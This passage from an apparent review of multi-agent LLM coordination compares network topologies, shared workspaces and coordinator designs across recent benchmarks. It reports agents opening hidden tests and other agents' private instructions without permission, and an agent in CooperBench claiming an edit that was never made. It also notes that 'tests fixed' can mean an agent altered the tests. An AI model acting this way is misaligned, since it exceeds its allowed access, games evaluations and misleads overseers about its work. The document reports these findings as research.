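- Complete graph: every agent can write to every other agent.

The diameter of a network is the number of links between its two most distant agents, counted along the shortest route. Suppose each of 16 agents knows a different fact and must learn the other 15. In every round, each agent sends everything it knows along all its links. A fact crosses one link per round, so the group needs at least as many rounds as the diameter.

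| Network of 16 agents | Links | Rounds | Messages per round | Total messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 15 | 15 | 30 | 450 |
| Ring | 16 | 8 | 32 | 256 |
| Tree with two branches at each agent | 15 | 7 | 30 | 210 |
| Star | 15 | 2 | 30 | 60 |
| Complete graph | 120 | 1 | 240 | 240 |

A chain of $n$ agents needs $n-1$ rounds of $2(n-1)$ messages each, while a complete graph needs one round of $n(n-1)$ messages. With 100 agents, a complete graph uses 9,900 messages per round, and a chain or a star uses 198.

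The star seems to need the fewest messages, but some of them are long. Each of the 16 agents has to receive 15 facts, so the group must read at least 240 facts in any network. In the first round of the star, the hub reads 15 facts and every other agent reads the hub's fact. The hub then sends each of them the 14 facts it still lacks. A star reduces the total reading only if the hub can condense what it receives. For example, if the group needs only the largest of 16 numbers, the other 15 agents can each send the hub one number, and the hub can send each of them the answer.

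### How the same links carry errors

In a complete graph, a false claim can reach all 15 other agents in one round, before anyone has checked it. In a chain, it reaches at most two agents in the first round, but a true message can change as agents retell it. If each retelling independently preserves the message with probability 0.95, the message crosses the whole chain intact with probability $0.95^{15} \approx 0.46$. The probability is about 0.90 between two outer agents in a star and 0.95 between any two agents in a complete graph.

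If the hub of a star stops, no two of the remaining agents can communicate. If the hub misreads a report, it can pass the mistake to everyone, and the other agents cannot compare what it told each of them. The hub also has to read 15 messages in a round while the others read one, so it is the most likely to overlook something. In a complete graph, the other 15 agents can still reach one another directly when one fails, and they can compare what any one of them said.

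### Agreement across a whole group

Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026), in *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, tested how networks affect coordination as part of MAFBench, a set of tests for the software that runs agent teams. They used five tasks from AgentsNet, a 2025 benchmark in which agents can write only to their neighbours:

- Colouring: neighbours must choose different colours.
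- Matching: agents must pair off with neighbours.
- Vertex cover: the group must select as few agents as possible while including at least one end of every link.
- Leader election: exactly one agent must become the leader.
- Consensus: all the agents must settle on the same value.

The experiments used the same model and prompts for groups of 4, 8, 16, 50 and 100 agents in six kinds of network. These were chains, hierarchies, complete graphs, small-world networks (mostly local links with a few long ones), scale-free networks (a few agents have very many links) and Delaunay networks (links join nearby points on a plane).

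Only the complete graph reached consensus consistently. With 100 agents, the consensus task had these costs:

| Network | Rounds | Tokens (millions) | Tokens per round (millions) | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete graph | 3 | 2.6 | 0.87 | 922 |
| Scale-free | 11 | 5.7 | 0.52 | 733 |
| Hierarchy | 15 | 8.3 | 0.56 | 959 |
| Small-world | 15 | 10.7 | 0.71 | 1,010 |
| Delaunay | 19 | 18.3 | 0.96 | 1,400 |

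The complete graph used few resources because it ran for only three rounds, but that number seems to reflect the experiment's limit rather than how quickly the agents agreed. Orogat and colleagues allowed $2D+1$ rounds, where $D$ is the network's diameter. This gives three rounds for a complete graph and 31 for a chain of 16 agents, which matches the number they report for the chain. The experiment therefore varied the time for discussion along with the network. (The Delaunay figures are identical to those the paper gives for matching, so one set may be a copying error.)

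This limit also casts doubt on Orogat and colleagues' explanation that the failures occur because sparse networks split into clusters that cannot merge within the available rounds. Every network had more than twice the rounds needed for a fact to cross it, so the agents had time to learn what the others thought. They probably failed to pass the information on or to act on it, so better models might reach consensus in sparser networks.

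Sparse networks did well when agents had to coordinate only with their neighbours. With 100 agents, success rates in colouring were between 81% and 98%. In matching with 50 agents, the success rate was 24% on the complete graph, 68% on the scale-free network and 80% on the hierarchy, though agents had 3 rounds on the complete graph and 11 and 13 on the other two. In these tasks, changing the network also changes the problem. For example, a chain of 16 agents needs only two colours, while a complete graph of the same size needs 16. Only consensus and leader election are the same problem in every network.

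In leader election, agents on a complete graph succeeded only in very small groups. Yet the paper recommends a complete or nearly complete network for this task.

Orogat and colleagues left out chains of 50 and 100 agents because those runs would have exceeded 40 rounds. They also excluded shared workspaces, where agents can see everything without links to one another. They ran each configuration once, so it is hard to say how much the results would vary between runs. The structure they call centralized is the complete graph, so the experiment cannot show whether a star with a capable hub would reach consensus more efficiently.

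### When talking takes time from the work

The agents in AgentsNet only communicate. In most jobs, agents also have to act, and time spent on messages delays the work. *COOP²* (Yang, Nourzad and colleagues, 2026) measured this in MA-Crafter, a game in which agents gather resources and make tools. The most valuable resources require better tools and several agents acting together.

The agents worked without messages, under a leader that coordinated the others, or in a chain where they spoke in turn before committing to plans. Each game ended when the agents ran out of steps or real time. The table shows average scores over five games.

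| Team | No messages | Leader | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 agents, Llama 4 Scout | 30 | 24 | 18 |
| 3 agents, GPT-5.4-mini | 147 | 39 | 29 |
| 3 agents, GPT-5.4 | 809 | 267 | 182 |
| 6 agents, Llama 4 Scout | 33 | 51 | 20 |
| 6 agents, GPT-5.4-mini | 87 | 142 | 27 |
| 6 agents, GPT-5.4 | 691 | 230 | 35 |

Agents communicating in a chain scored lowest in every row. Six GPT-5.4 agents completed 68 steps without messages, 46 with a leader and 21 in a chain. Discussion improved their plans in that they no longer tried to collect resources without the necessary tools. But agents in a chain tended to follow the earlier speakers, which made them slower to move on to more valuable resources.

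A leader helped the two weaker models, GPT-5.4-mini and Llama 4 Scout, in teams of six but not in teams of three. Scores varied so much between games that chance could explain the gain for GPT-5.4-mini, but the gain for Llama 4 Scout is clearer. For GPT-5.4, a leader reduced the score by two-thirds at both team sizes, probably because the agents could already make good plans alone and lost time waiting for instructions.

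A network can also change during a job. Yang and colleagues built a program that checks the agents' plans before they act. If a plan seems likely to fail, for example because too few agents are going to the right place, the program opens a temporary channel for the agents involved. They report that this improved task success but required more messages and more decision time.

In an older study, *MultiAgentBench* (Zhu, Du and colleagues, 2025), agents with different research backgrounds wrote a joint proposal. The study compared a star with a central planner, a tree with several levels of planners, a chain, and a mesh in which agents wrote directly to one another. The mesh did best overall, although the star had similar task scores. The tree had the lowest scores and used many tokens.

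These results are weak evidence about the effect of network structure alone, because the comparison also changed who made the decisions. Planners assigned the work in the star and tree, while the agents in the mesh and chain planned it themselves. Zhu and colleagues also show the scores only in a chart and used models such as GPT-4o-mini, which are now far behind the best available.

### Knowing that some agents are hidden

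A restricted network may affect agents partly because they know about the restriction. El Mir and colleagues tested this in the four-player stag hunt described earlier, in which every agent sends one word before choosing. In the open network, everyone saw all the words. In the ring, each agent saw only its two neighbours' words. In the star, the hub saw every word and the others saw only the hub's.

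In one version, the prompt told the agents which other agents' messages they could see. In another, the program hid the same messages without telling the agents. The table shows how often all four agents hunted stag.

| Network | Agents told what they could see | Agents not told |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 70% | 100% |
| Ring | 5% | 100% |
| Star | 0% | 80% |

Agents in the ring always cooperated when they did not know that any messages were missing, so missing messages alone cannot explain the failures. The paper suggests that agents who knew about the restriction began to worry about what the hidden players intended. Cooperation in the ring with a disclosed restriction varied greatly by model, with Llama hunting stag 67% of the time and Mixtral only 7%.

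But the two versions also differed in other ways. The prompt that disclosed the restriction included the question "Is it safe to cooperate?" The other prompt omitted the number of players, and its record of earlier rounds left out the hidden agents' moves. The added question is probably not the whole explanation, because agents in the open network seem to have received it too and still cooperated in 70% of rounds. To isolate the effect of awareness, an experimenter would have to change only the sentence about who could see whom.

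Hiding the restriction was also harmless here because the hidden agents intended to cooperate. If a task depended on a fact that one of them held, an agent that did not know it was missing a message would have no reason to ask for it.

El Mir and colleagues also tested a star with the dishonest agent, which announced "stag" but hunted hare. In the open network, the other agents chose stag 50% of the time. In a star with a disclosed restriction, this fell to 28% when the dishonest agent was not the hub and 13% when it was. El Mir and colleagues conclude that the star makes the damage worse.

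The payoffs suggest the opposite. If one agent always hunts hare, the others cannot earn the 10 points for hunting stag together, so their best response is to hunt hare for a certain 3 points. These other agents earned an average of 1.5 points per round in the open network, 2.2 in the star with an honest hub and 2.6 in the star with a dishonest hub. The restriction had already made agents reluctant to hunt stag, and they chose it only 24% of the time even when everyone was honest. Hunting stag less often reduced their losses to the dishonest agent but caused far larger losses when everyone was honest.

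### When a larger group splits

The number of agents can matter as much as the links between them. In *Flag Game*, a study from Harvard University and NTT Research, Pavlova and Tanaka (2026) gave each agent a small piece of a flag image and asked the group to identify the country. Some pieces are much more useful than others. For example, a piece with only red and white could belong to either France or Peru, while a blue piece rules out Peru.

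In the main experiment, one agent at a time told another its guess. Each agent kept its own piece and could remember up to eight messages. The average share of GPT-4o agents that ended with the right answer was highest in groups of 16 and lower in larger groups.

How groups failed also changed with their size. Small groups were more likely to agree on the wrong country, while large groups more often split between the right country and one with a similar flag. In one example, four agents had too little evidence to identify France, 16 agreed on France, and 64 split between France and Peru. Larger groups had more useful pieces, but also more pieces that seemed to support the wrong answer.

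The best size of 16 may depend on the memory limit. An agent can remember messages from about half of the others in a group of 16, but from at most an eighth in a group of 64. A longer memory might allow larger groups to agree. The measure of accuracy also matters, because a group in which 60% of agents choose France and 40% choose Peru scores only 60%, although a majority vote would give the right answer.

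Pavlova and Tanaka also compared three ways of communicating in groups of eight, using the same flags and pieces. Agents talked in pairs, saw everyone's guesses, or reported to a manager that had no piece of the flag. GPT-4o groups did better than GPT-5.4 groups when talking in pairs, but worse when everyone saw all the guesses. With the same observers, accuracy was 57% under a GPT-5.4 manager and about 48% under a GPT-4o manager. This is direct evidence that how well a star network performs depends on the agent at its centre.

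Instructions had a larger effect. When all guesses were public, changing what the prompt said about using other agents' reports raised accuracy from 54% to 81%. This was an agent intervention, since the agents received the same reports. In pairs, encouraging agents to rely on others helped, but encouraging it too strongly could spread wrong guesses. Pavlova and Tanaka warn against drawing conclusions about agents in real use from this simple game.

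### Which failures go with which network

If networks cause different failures, a record of what went wrong might help a designer decide which links to change. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Know the Shape, Find the Fault*, looked for such a pattern in 851 traces from the MAST collection described earlier. They found a different set of common failures in each of the three structures these traces contain:

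- Layered systems, in which work passes from one stage to the next, more often had agents that withheld information or ignored what others had told them.
- Centralized systems more often had failures in checking the result.
- Systems with a shared message pool, which all agents can read, more often had agents that departed from the task's requirements, contradicted earlier work or acted against their own reasoning.

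These patterns are plausible, because a fact that one stage leaves out may never reach the later stages, and a hub may be the only agent that can check the whole result. But all 256 layered traces came from the ChatDev framework, all 165 centralized traces from Magentic, and all 430 message-pool traces from MetaGPT. These frameworks also differ in their prompts and roles, so the data cannot show whether the network caused the differences.

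The statistical test has a problem as well. Liu and colleagues used a chi-squared test, which compares the number of failures of each type with the number expected if network and failure type were unrelated. Its degrees of freedom are

$$(\text{number of networks} - 1)(\text{number of failure types} - 1).$$

The reported 39 degrees of freedom equal $3 \times 13$, which implies four types of network and 14 types of failure. But the 851 traces include no decentralized systems, the fourth type of network in the scheme. A row with no traces has expected counts of zero, so the test cannot include it. With three types of network, there should be $2 \times 13 = 26$ degrees of freedom. This correction would not remove the association, because the reported chi-squared value of 409.9 is even less likely to arise by chance with 26 degrees of freedom. The test also assumes that the counts are independent,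 but one trace can have several failure labels.

To separate the effect of the network from that of the framework, Liu and colleagues used a single program to generate another 408 traces, 102 for each of the four networks. They kept the log format and the agents' names the same and changed only the links and the pattern of repeated steps. Their analysis tool identified the correct network in 76.5% of these traces, compared with 25% for random guesses. The network therefore leaves recognizable signs in the messages even when the framework is the same.

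This does not show that the network changes which failures occur. For the controlled traces, the paper describes the pattern of failures only as qualitatively consistent with the others and gives no counts. Most of these traces also contained faults the researchers had inserted, which would influence the types of failure they found.

The patterns may still help diagnose failures. Liu and colleagues gave a small language model the network's name, the usual frequency of each failure in that network and a short description of what tends to go wrong. Its score for labelling failures rose from 0.173 to 0.350 on a scale from 0 to 1, while a larger model's score rose only from 0.372 to 0.399. Some of this gain may come from the information about which failures are common in a particular framework.

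### Why the best network differs

These studies reach different conclusions partly because they limit different resources. Suppose 16 agents need to find the largest of their numbers, and each round takes 10 seconds plus 1 second for every message the busiest agent reads. In a complete graph, every agent reads 15 messages in a single round, so the group finishes in 25 seconds after reading 240 messages. A star takes 36 seconds but needs only 30 messages. A chain also needs only 30 messages if agents pass along the largest number so far in each direction, but takes 165 seconds. The best choice is therefore the complete graph when time is short and the star when the total number of messages read must stay low. If agents can do their work without knowing the answer, they would do better not to communicate at all.

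This helps explain why links to everyone were so valuable in the consensus task, while GPT-5.4 agents in MA-Crafter did best without messages. A group can't reach consensus unless information spreads to all its members, but an agent gathering wood can make progress alone. Kim and colleagues also found that centralized teams did best in finance and decentralized ones in web research. Some researchers therefore use algorithms to search for a suitable network for each task.

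The studies also count success differently. One agent that disagrees makes a consensus run fail, but in a flag game with 16 agents it lowers the score by only about 6 points. A research proposal needs one good final version, even if some agents would have written it differently.

Papers also use the same name for different arrangements. "Centralized" means a complete graph in Orogat and colleagues' experiment and a leader with workers in Yang and colleagues' game. Adding a leader or planner changes who makes decisions as well as who can communicate, so comparisons that add one cannot isolate the effect of the communication links.

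El Mir and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of network structure in the version of their experiment where agents did not know about the restrictions on messaging. The prompts, number of rounds and decision-makers were the same in all three networks. The ring did as well as the open network. In the star, all four agents still cooperated in 80% of rounds. But this was an easy test, because none of the agents was dishonest and none could gain by hunting hare if the others hunted stag.

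## Shared files, notes and repositories

Agents can coordinate without messaging each other by writing to a place they can all read, such as a notes file or a code repository, and acting on what they find there. The writer doesn't need to know who will read an entry, and others may read it hours later. Agents that can't message each other, such as a team that shares only a patient's notes, have no other way to coordinate.

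### Blackboards and trails

In the 1970s, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built Hearsay-II, a speech recognition program made up of separate modules, each covering one subject, such as syllables, words or grammar. The modules wrote their guesses on a shared data structure, the blackboard, and a scheduler chose which module would work next. If one module listed both "ship" and "chip" as guesses for a sound, a grammar module could use the neighbouring words to favour one. Programs with this design became known as blackboard systems.

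Stigmergy is coordination through traces that agents leave in their environment. The biologist Pierre-Paul Grassé coined the word in 1959 to explain how termites build a nest without a plan or a leader. A termite drops a pellet of soil, which makes other termites more likely to drop theirs in the same place, and the pile grows into a pillar. Ants find short routes in a similar way. They leave a scent as they walk, and those on a shorter route return sooner, so the scent there builds up faster and attracts more ants. The scent also evaporates, so trails to exhausted food disappear, whereas notes in a file stay until somebody deletes them.

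Coding agents use both forms. A shared task list works like a blackboard, while a half-finished function is a trace that influences what the next agent writes, even if the agent that wrote it left no note.

### How a shared workspace fails

Suppose agent A reads a file that defines a function `price(net, tax)` and starts writing code that uses it. Meanwhile, agent B changes the definition to `price(tax, net)`. A's code now matches the old definition instead of the current one, a problem called a stale read. The agents may not notice until somebody runs the combined program.

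Two agents can also edit the same file. If each saves the whole file, the later save erases the earlier one. Git, which most developers use to track code, guards against this. Each agent records its changes as commits on a branch, and Git later merges the branches and reports a conflict if both changed the same lines. But Git compares only text. Research on merging, which *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) summarizes, distinguishes textual interference from syntactic interference (the merged text is not valid code), build interference (the program does not build) and semantic interference (the program runs but does the wrong thing). The swapped arguments in `price` are an example of semantic interference, and Git would merge them without a warning if they were in different files.

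Notes can also mislead. "Tests fixed" might mean that an agent repaired the code or that it changed the tests. "Working on the login page" may still be true, or the agent may have crashed since writing it.

Two agents can duplicate work if both read a task list before either claims a task. To prevent this, claims must be atomic, meaning that an agent checks whether a task is free and takes it in a single step that no other agent can interrupt. Giving each agent its own copy of the files does not prevent duplication, since an agent can still work on a task that another has already finished. Course slides from UT Austin treat atomic claims and file isolation as separate needs, and note that any method of one can be combined with any method of the other.

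### What each safeguard prevents

The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists several ways to keep coding sessions from conflicting. One session can do all the editing while the others review, each session can edit only the files assigned to it, or each can have its own worktree, a separate working copy of the repository with its own branch. Worktrees don't isolate sessions completely, because they share the repository's history and some settings.

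| Safeguard | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| File ownership | Two agents editing the same file | Code in one file relies on an old version of another |
| Separate working copies | Overwritten edits, and tests that fail because of someone else's unfinished work | Agents make incompatible choices and find out only when they merge |
| Version check before each write | Edits based on files that have since changed | Agents make incompatible assumptions in files that neither has read |
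| Tests before each merge | Changes that break anything the tests cover | Failures that no test covers, and duplicated work |

Geng and Neubig (2026), in *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, compared separate working copies with a shared workspace. In the first condition, a manager agent divided a job among engineer agents, each with its own worktree. The engineers tested their own work before committing it, and the manager merged it. In the second, the engineers shared one workspace and were only told not to interfere with each other. The benchmarks were Commit0-Lite, in which agents write the missing code of 16 Python libraries, and PaperBench, in which they write the code to reproduce a research paper.

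Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management*, repeated the comparison on Commit0-Lite with a newer model and added a system of their own, STORM. The scores, in percent, were:

| Arrangement | Geng and Neubig, Commit0-Lite | Geng and Neubig, PaperBench | Liu and colleagues, Commit0-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 53.1 | 57.2 | 66.4 |
| Shared workspace, instructions only | 56.1 | 55.5 | 65.4 |
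| Separate working copies | 59.1 | 63.3 | 63.8 |
| Shared workspace with STORM | – | – | 82.5 |

Separate copies helped in the earlier study but not in the later one, which used the same worktree system as its baseline. The earlier study ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the later one ran Claude Sonnet 4.6. The gaps on Commit0-Lite are also small enough that the two studies may not disagree.

In STORM, every file has a version number that rises by one with each change, and a program records the version of each file an agent has read. It accepts a write only if

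$$v_g^{\text{read}} = v_g^{\text{current}} \quad \text{for every file } g \text{ the agent has read.}$$

In the earlier example, A has read version 3 of the file that defines `price`, and B's change creates version 4, so the program rejects A's next write, even to a different file. A then receives a list of the out-of-date files, the current text of the file it wants to change, and a short reservation on that file, so that two agents can't keep invalidating each other's work indefinitely. This is the same principle as an optimistic transaction, but the agent loses one write in a conflict instead of the whole job.

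The check may not account for all of STORM's gain, because its engineers also had instructions to put a comment above every edit saying who made it and why, and Liu and colleagues report no test of the comments alone. One author also works at Cortices AI, which makes software for managing agents. With two other models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro, STORM's average score per library was lower than a single agent's (70.5% against 75.3%, and 63.2% against 65.2%). STORM did better than the single agent when every test counted equally, which gives large libraries more weight. A team with a write check therefore seems most useful on projects too big for one agent to finish.

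File ownership is harder to maintain as a team grows. STORM's manager was supposed to give each engineer different files, but 21.7% of first-round tasks overlapped with another engineer's files on teams of up to four engineers, and 35.1% did on teams of up to eight.

Separate copies create extra work because somebody has to merge them one at a time. On Commit0-Lite, Geng and Neubig's team of agents took 1,583 seconds with Claude Sonnet 4.5, more than twice the single agent's 693, and cost about four times as much. The team also used 313 rounds of reasoning and acting on average, compared with 84.5 for the single agent. Geng and Neubig raised the single agent's limit from 100 rounds to 200 and saw little improvement. This doesn't settle whether more work would have helped, since the single agent was already stopping before round 100 on average.

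Stricter checks before merging also take time. On eight of the libraries, the pass rate was 60.2% when the manager reviewed the code in every round and 55.1% when the engineers checked their own work, but the manager's reviews raised the running time from 2,244 to 3,689 seconds.

### Two agents with separate copies

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents working on separate copies of the code could keep their work compatible by talking. Each of the 652 tasks asks two agents to add different features to the same open-source program. The features can work together, but they usually require changes to the same or related code. Each agent knows only its own feature and works in its own container, but it can message the other agent at any time. At the end, a program merges the two sets of changes and runs the tests for both features.

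Pairs of agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent that built both features. The single agent did not need to coordinate and could also read both feature descriptions, so the gap reflects the effect of dividing the information as well as the work. The models date from 2025, and the gap may be smaller for newer ones.

Messages made merge conflicts less common for most models but did not significantly change any model's success rate. Agents spent up to 20% of their steps on messages. When they sent a plan in the first turn, 29.4% of runs ended in a merge conflict, compared with 51.5% when they didn't. Runs without conflicts also contained more references to particular files and line numbers. Khatua and colleagues explain that the agents had learned from each other where to edit but not what to build. In one case, two agents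 agreed on who would change which lines but failed because they hadn't discussed the values their code should use.

Working in separate copies also made it hard for agents to verify each other's promises. One agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported that it had done so. Its partner relied on the report and had no way to verify it, but the code was missing from the merged program. The researchers read 50 failed runs closely and attributed 32% of the failures to broken or unverifiable commitments, 42% to agents ignoring what a partner had clearly told them, and 26% to poor communication, such as unanswered questions. A natural next test would be to let each agent read the other's branch.

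In a smaller experiment with 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some of this decline may not come from coordination. If each extra agent adds another feature that has to work, and features succeed or fail independently, a rate of 68.6% for two features implies 57% for three and 47% for four. The measured rates are lower, which suggests that coordination also became harder.

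### Swarms that build a game

Anthropic ran a larger test, in which groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game playable on the web. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the group shared a forum and a code repository. Anthropic compared five of its models: Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. It also tried three prompts. In the first, it told the agents only to form teams and work together. In the second, it specified the kinds of team to form, such as programming, art and play-testing. In the third, it made one agent the chief executive and told the rest to take assignments from that agent.

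Anthropic tracked two measures. One was the share of pull requests that were part of the main version by the end. A pull request is a proposal to merge a branch, so a low share means that much of the work went unused. The other was code sharing, the proportion of an agent's files that other agents wrote. The average gives more weight to files in which the agent wrote more. For example, if an agent wrote 80 of the 100 lines in one file and 10 of the 100 lines in another, its score is

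$$\tfrac{80}{90}\times 0.2 + \tfrac{10}{90}\times 0.9 \approx 0.28.$$

An agent that never touches a file anyone else edits scores 0.

Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents worked on the same files but merged few of their changes. In groups of 80, they opened 876 and 980 pull requests respectively and closed few of them. Their pull requests often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. The share that both models merged fell steeply as the groups grew. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their pull requests, but the median agent wrote nearly all the code in its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents kept merging a high share of their pull requests while also working on files with others, although code sharing was fairly low for all five models.

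The second measure is necessary because agents can avoid conflicts by not working together. If 80 agents each wrote a separate game in a separate folder, they could merge every pull request, but the group would have 80 small games instead of one large one. A designer who rewards agents for avoiding conflicts, or who gives each file a single owner, may get this result.

However, agents that share few files may still be well organized. Human programmers often try to give each part of a program a clear owner and agree on how the parts connect. Anthropic's measures cannot distinguish this kind of organization from isolation. The quality of the games doesn't help either, because all of them, including Sonnet 5's, were bad. They did not run at human speed, and players could not understand the interfaces.

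Anthropic says the prompts made little difference but gives no figures, and its charts average results across the three prompts. The chief executive's authority also seems to have come only from the instructions, so the experiment doesn't show what an enforced hierarchy would do. Groups with the same tools and the same 12 hours worked very differently depending on the model.

### A network of messages, reads and writes

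The finished code reveals little about how agents produced it. Destefanis and Aste (2026), in *When Agents Coordinate*, reconstructed the process from the logs of 1,902 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6. They drew each run as a network in which agents and files are points. Arrows run from agent to agent for a message, from agent to file for a write, and from file to agent for a read. If one agent writes a plan and three others read it, the network shows one arrow into the file and three out of it. Each arrow has a time, a size and an estimated token count, so messages and file use appear on the same timeline. The method misses reads and writes that agents make through the command line.

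Each team worked on one of two kinds of programming task. In the specification task, the description of an order-processing function was split into four parts, and agents had to combine what they knew. In the chain task, each agent wrote one or more consecutive steps of a calculation and had to agree on the data format with its neighbours. Destefanis and Aste varied the number of agents, whether one had the title of coordinator, and whether the team was allowed, required or forbidden to coordinate through shared files.

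The task largely determined who talked to whom. In teams of eight, the average agent exchanged repeated messages with 5.5 of its seven team-mates on the specification task and 3.0 on the chain task. With 16 agents on a longer chain, the average fell to 0.28 of 15 team-mates, because agents either wrote to the whole team or relied on files. Total messages on that chain rose from 21 with four agents to 47 with eight, and stayed at 47 with 16. Giving one agent the title of coordinator did not make it a hub for the team's messages.

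On the specification task, requiring teams to use files reduced the tokens they wrote by about 25% with four agents and 42% with eight. This is because eight agents who each have to tell the other seven something need $8 \times 7 = 56$ separate messages, but only 8 files. The others still have to read each file, so files save more writing than reading. On the chain task, where agents already passed their work through files, the same rule increased the tokens written by 17% with four agents and 10% with eight.

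The 42% figure probably overstates what a well-sized team would save. The specification had only four parts, so four agents in a team of eight held none of it, and those four sent 62% of the messages. The rule to use files also seems to have been an instruction, since agents under it could still send messages and sometimes did. That would make it an agent intervention, and closing the message channel might have a different effect.

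One failure came entirely from how the steps were divided between agents. In an eight-step invoice calculation, teams of two and four succeeded in nine of ten runs, while teams of eight failed in all ten. The instructions for step 7 were to pass on the tax unrounded, and those for step 8 were to round every figure once at the end. In the smaller teams, one agent had both instructions, but in teams of eight, two agents had one each. They discussed rounding in every run and never settled it. Assigning both steps to one agent avoids the problem, and a shared file that states the rule for the whole calculation might too.

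Agents also read files that nobody meant them to see. They opened the hidden tests in 234 of the main runs, although no prompt mentioned these tests, and opened another agent's private instructions in 129. Destefanis and Aste then repeated the most important conditions with harmless decoys in place of these files, and agents opened the decoy tests in 80% of those 244 runs. A shared workspace therefore needs permissions that stop agents from reading private material, because leaving it out of the instructions is not enough. In the repeated runs, requiring agents to use files still cut messages from 134 to 26 per run when two agents had contradictory rules.

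Even averages over ten runs could vary widely. Destefanis and Aste collected two sets of runs for some conditions, using identical prompts and the same model. In one condition of the specification task, teams averaged 31.4 messages per run in one set and 2.0 in the other. Results on the chain task were nearly the same in both sets.

### What developers report

Companies that run large teams of coding agents have published accounts of what worked for them. These accounts have no comparison groups, several things changed at once, and the companies sell the products they describe. However, the accounts cover projects far larger than any of the experiments.

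*Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin, 2026) describes how Cursor, which makes a code editor with AI agents, ran hundreds of agents on one project. At first, agents of equal standing claimed tasks in a shared file protected by a lock. They held the lock too long, forgot to release it, or changed the file without taking the lock. Twenty agents slowed to the speed of two or three. Cursor replaced the lock with a rule that a write fails if the file has changed since the agent read it, much like STORM's check. This was more reliable, but the agents made small, safe changes and avoided the hard problems. Cursor got better results after it split the agents into planners, which create tasks, and workers, which carry them out.

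That sequence fits the pattern in Anthropic's game experiment, where removing collisions did not by itself make agents take on joint work. Cursor also removed an agent whose job was to check quality and resolve conflicts, because it delayed the others more than it helped. Lin reports that hundreds of workers then committed to the same branch with few conflicts, and that the wording of the prompts mattered more than the surrounding software or the choice of model.

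*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, 2026) describes how 16 agents running Opus 4.6 at Anthropic wrote a 100,000-line C compiler in two weeks for nearly $20,000. Each agent had its own copy of the repository and claimed a task by adding a small file with the task's name. If two agents claimed the same task, Git rejected the later claim. This lock caused fewer problems than Cursor's, perhaps because it blocked only agents that wanted the same task. Merge conflicts were frequent, but the agents could usually resolve them. Late in the project, new features often broke old ones, so Carlini added automatic tests that stopped such changes from entering the shared version.

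The claims stopped working when the agents tried to compile Linux. Until then, each agent had worked on a different failing test. Linux was one huge task, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini solved this with a new test program that compiled most of Linux with GCC, an established compiler, and used the agents' compiler only for a random selection of files. If the result failed, the fault had to involve those files. Different agents got different selections and found different bugs, so they could work in parallel again.

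## One coordinator, a team lead or equal peers

Cursor's coding agents did better once some of them planned and others carried out the plans, which changed who made the decisions. A group's decisions depend on who knows what each user needs, who sets priorities, and who can commit the group, for example by placing an order that nobody can later change. A designer can give all three roles to one agent or divide them among several.

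| Arrangement | Knows the users' needs | Sets priorities | Can commit the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal peers | Each agent knows its own user's | Nobody, unless the agents agree | Depends on the tools |
| Team with an advisory lead | Each agent knows its own user's, and the lead has to ask | The lead | Depends on the tools |
| Team whose lead holds the tools | Each agent knows its own user's, and the lead has to ask | The lead | The lead |
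| One coordinator | The coordinator | The coordinator | The coordinator |

Giving an agent a title may change very little by itself. In Anthropic's game-building experiment, a prompt that made one agent the chief executive had little effect. The hub of a star network is not necessarily a coordinator either, because it may do nothing more than pass on messages.

### Separate agents for separate users

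*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared these arrangements in situations where several people each send a request that draws on the same limited resource. In a peer-to-peer team, each person has an agent, and the agents can message one another. A silent team is the same, except that the agents can't message one another. A coordinator is a single agent that receives everyone's requests. The study came from a research fellowship at Anthropic and used up to five models in each environment: Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, two versions of GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.8-max.

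There were 77 scenarios in four environments, where the agents shared either a token budget, a code-merging queue, a clinic's calendar, or a group order or booking. The researchers plan to release all but the three code-merging scenarios as a benchmark called MAMUBench. The table shows the results for the two Claude models. The first three rows are percentages of the best achievable outcome, and the last row is the percentage of episodes in which the group honoured one user's particular request.

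| Environment | Peers, Opus 5 | Coordinator, Opus 5 | Peers, Sonnet 5 | Coordinator, Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | 30 | 64 | 12 | 32 |
| Merge queue | 81 | 92 | 78 | 93 |
| Clinic | 70.5 | 84.3 | 65.3 | 74.2 |
| Group order | 44 | 88 | 37 | 75 |

The simulated users followed scripts, and in two environments a language model wrote some of their replies. A real user might notice a stalled job and step in, so the results apply best to agents that people leave to work alone. Programs scored all the outcomes in the table from each episode's records, without using a model's judgement.

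### A shared token budget

In one scenario, four researchers' agents share 100 million tokens overnight, but their work needs 288 million. Nadia has 40 jobs that executives need for a launch decision. Viktor has 10 runs for a paper, and the later ones add less than the first few. Omar has 40 routine checks, and Rosa has a two-stage build that can wait until Friday.

All the jobs start automatically within about 25 minutes and together use about 320,000 tokens a minute. If no agent intervenes, the budget runs out after a little over five hours. Nadia's, Viktor's and Omar's jobs each need 15 hours, so they stop about a third of the way through and earn nothing. This helps explain why silent teams reached only 7% of the optimum with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5.

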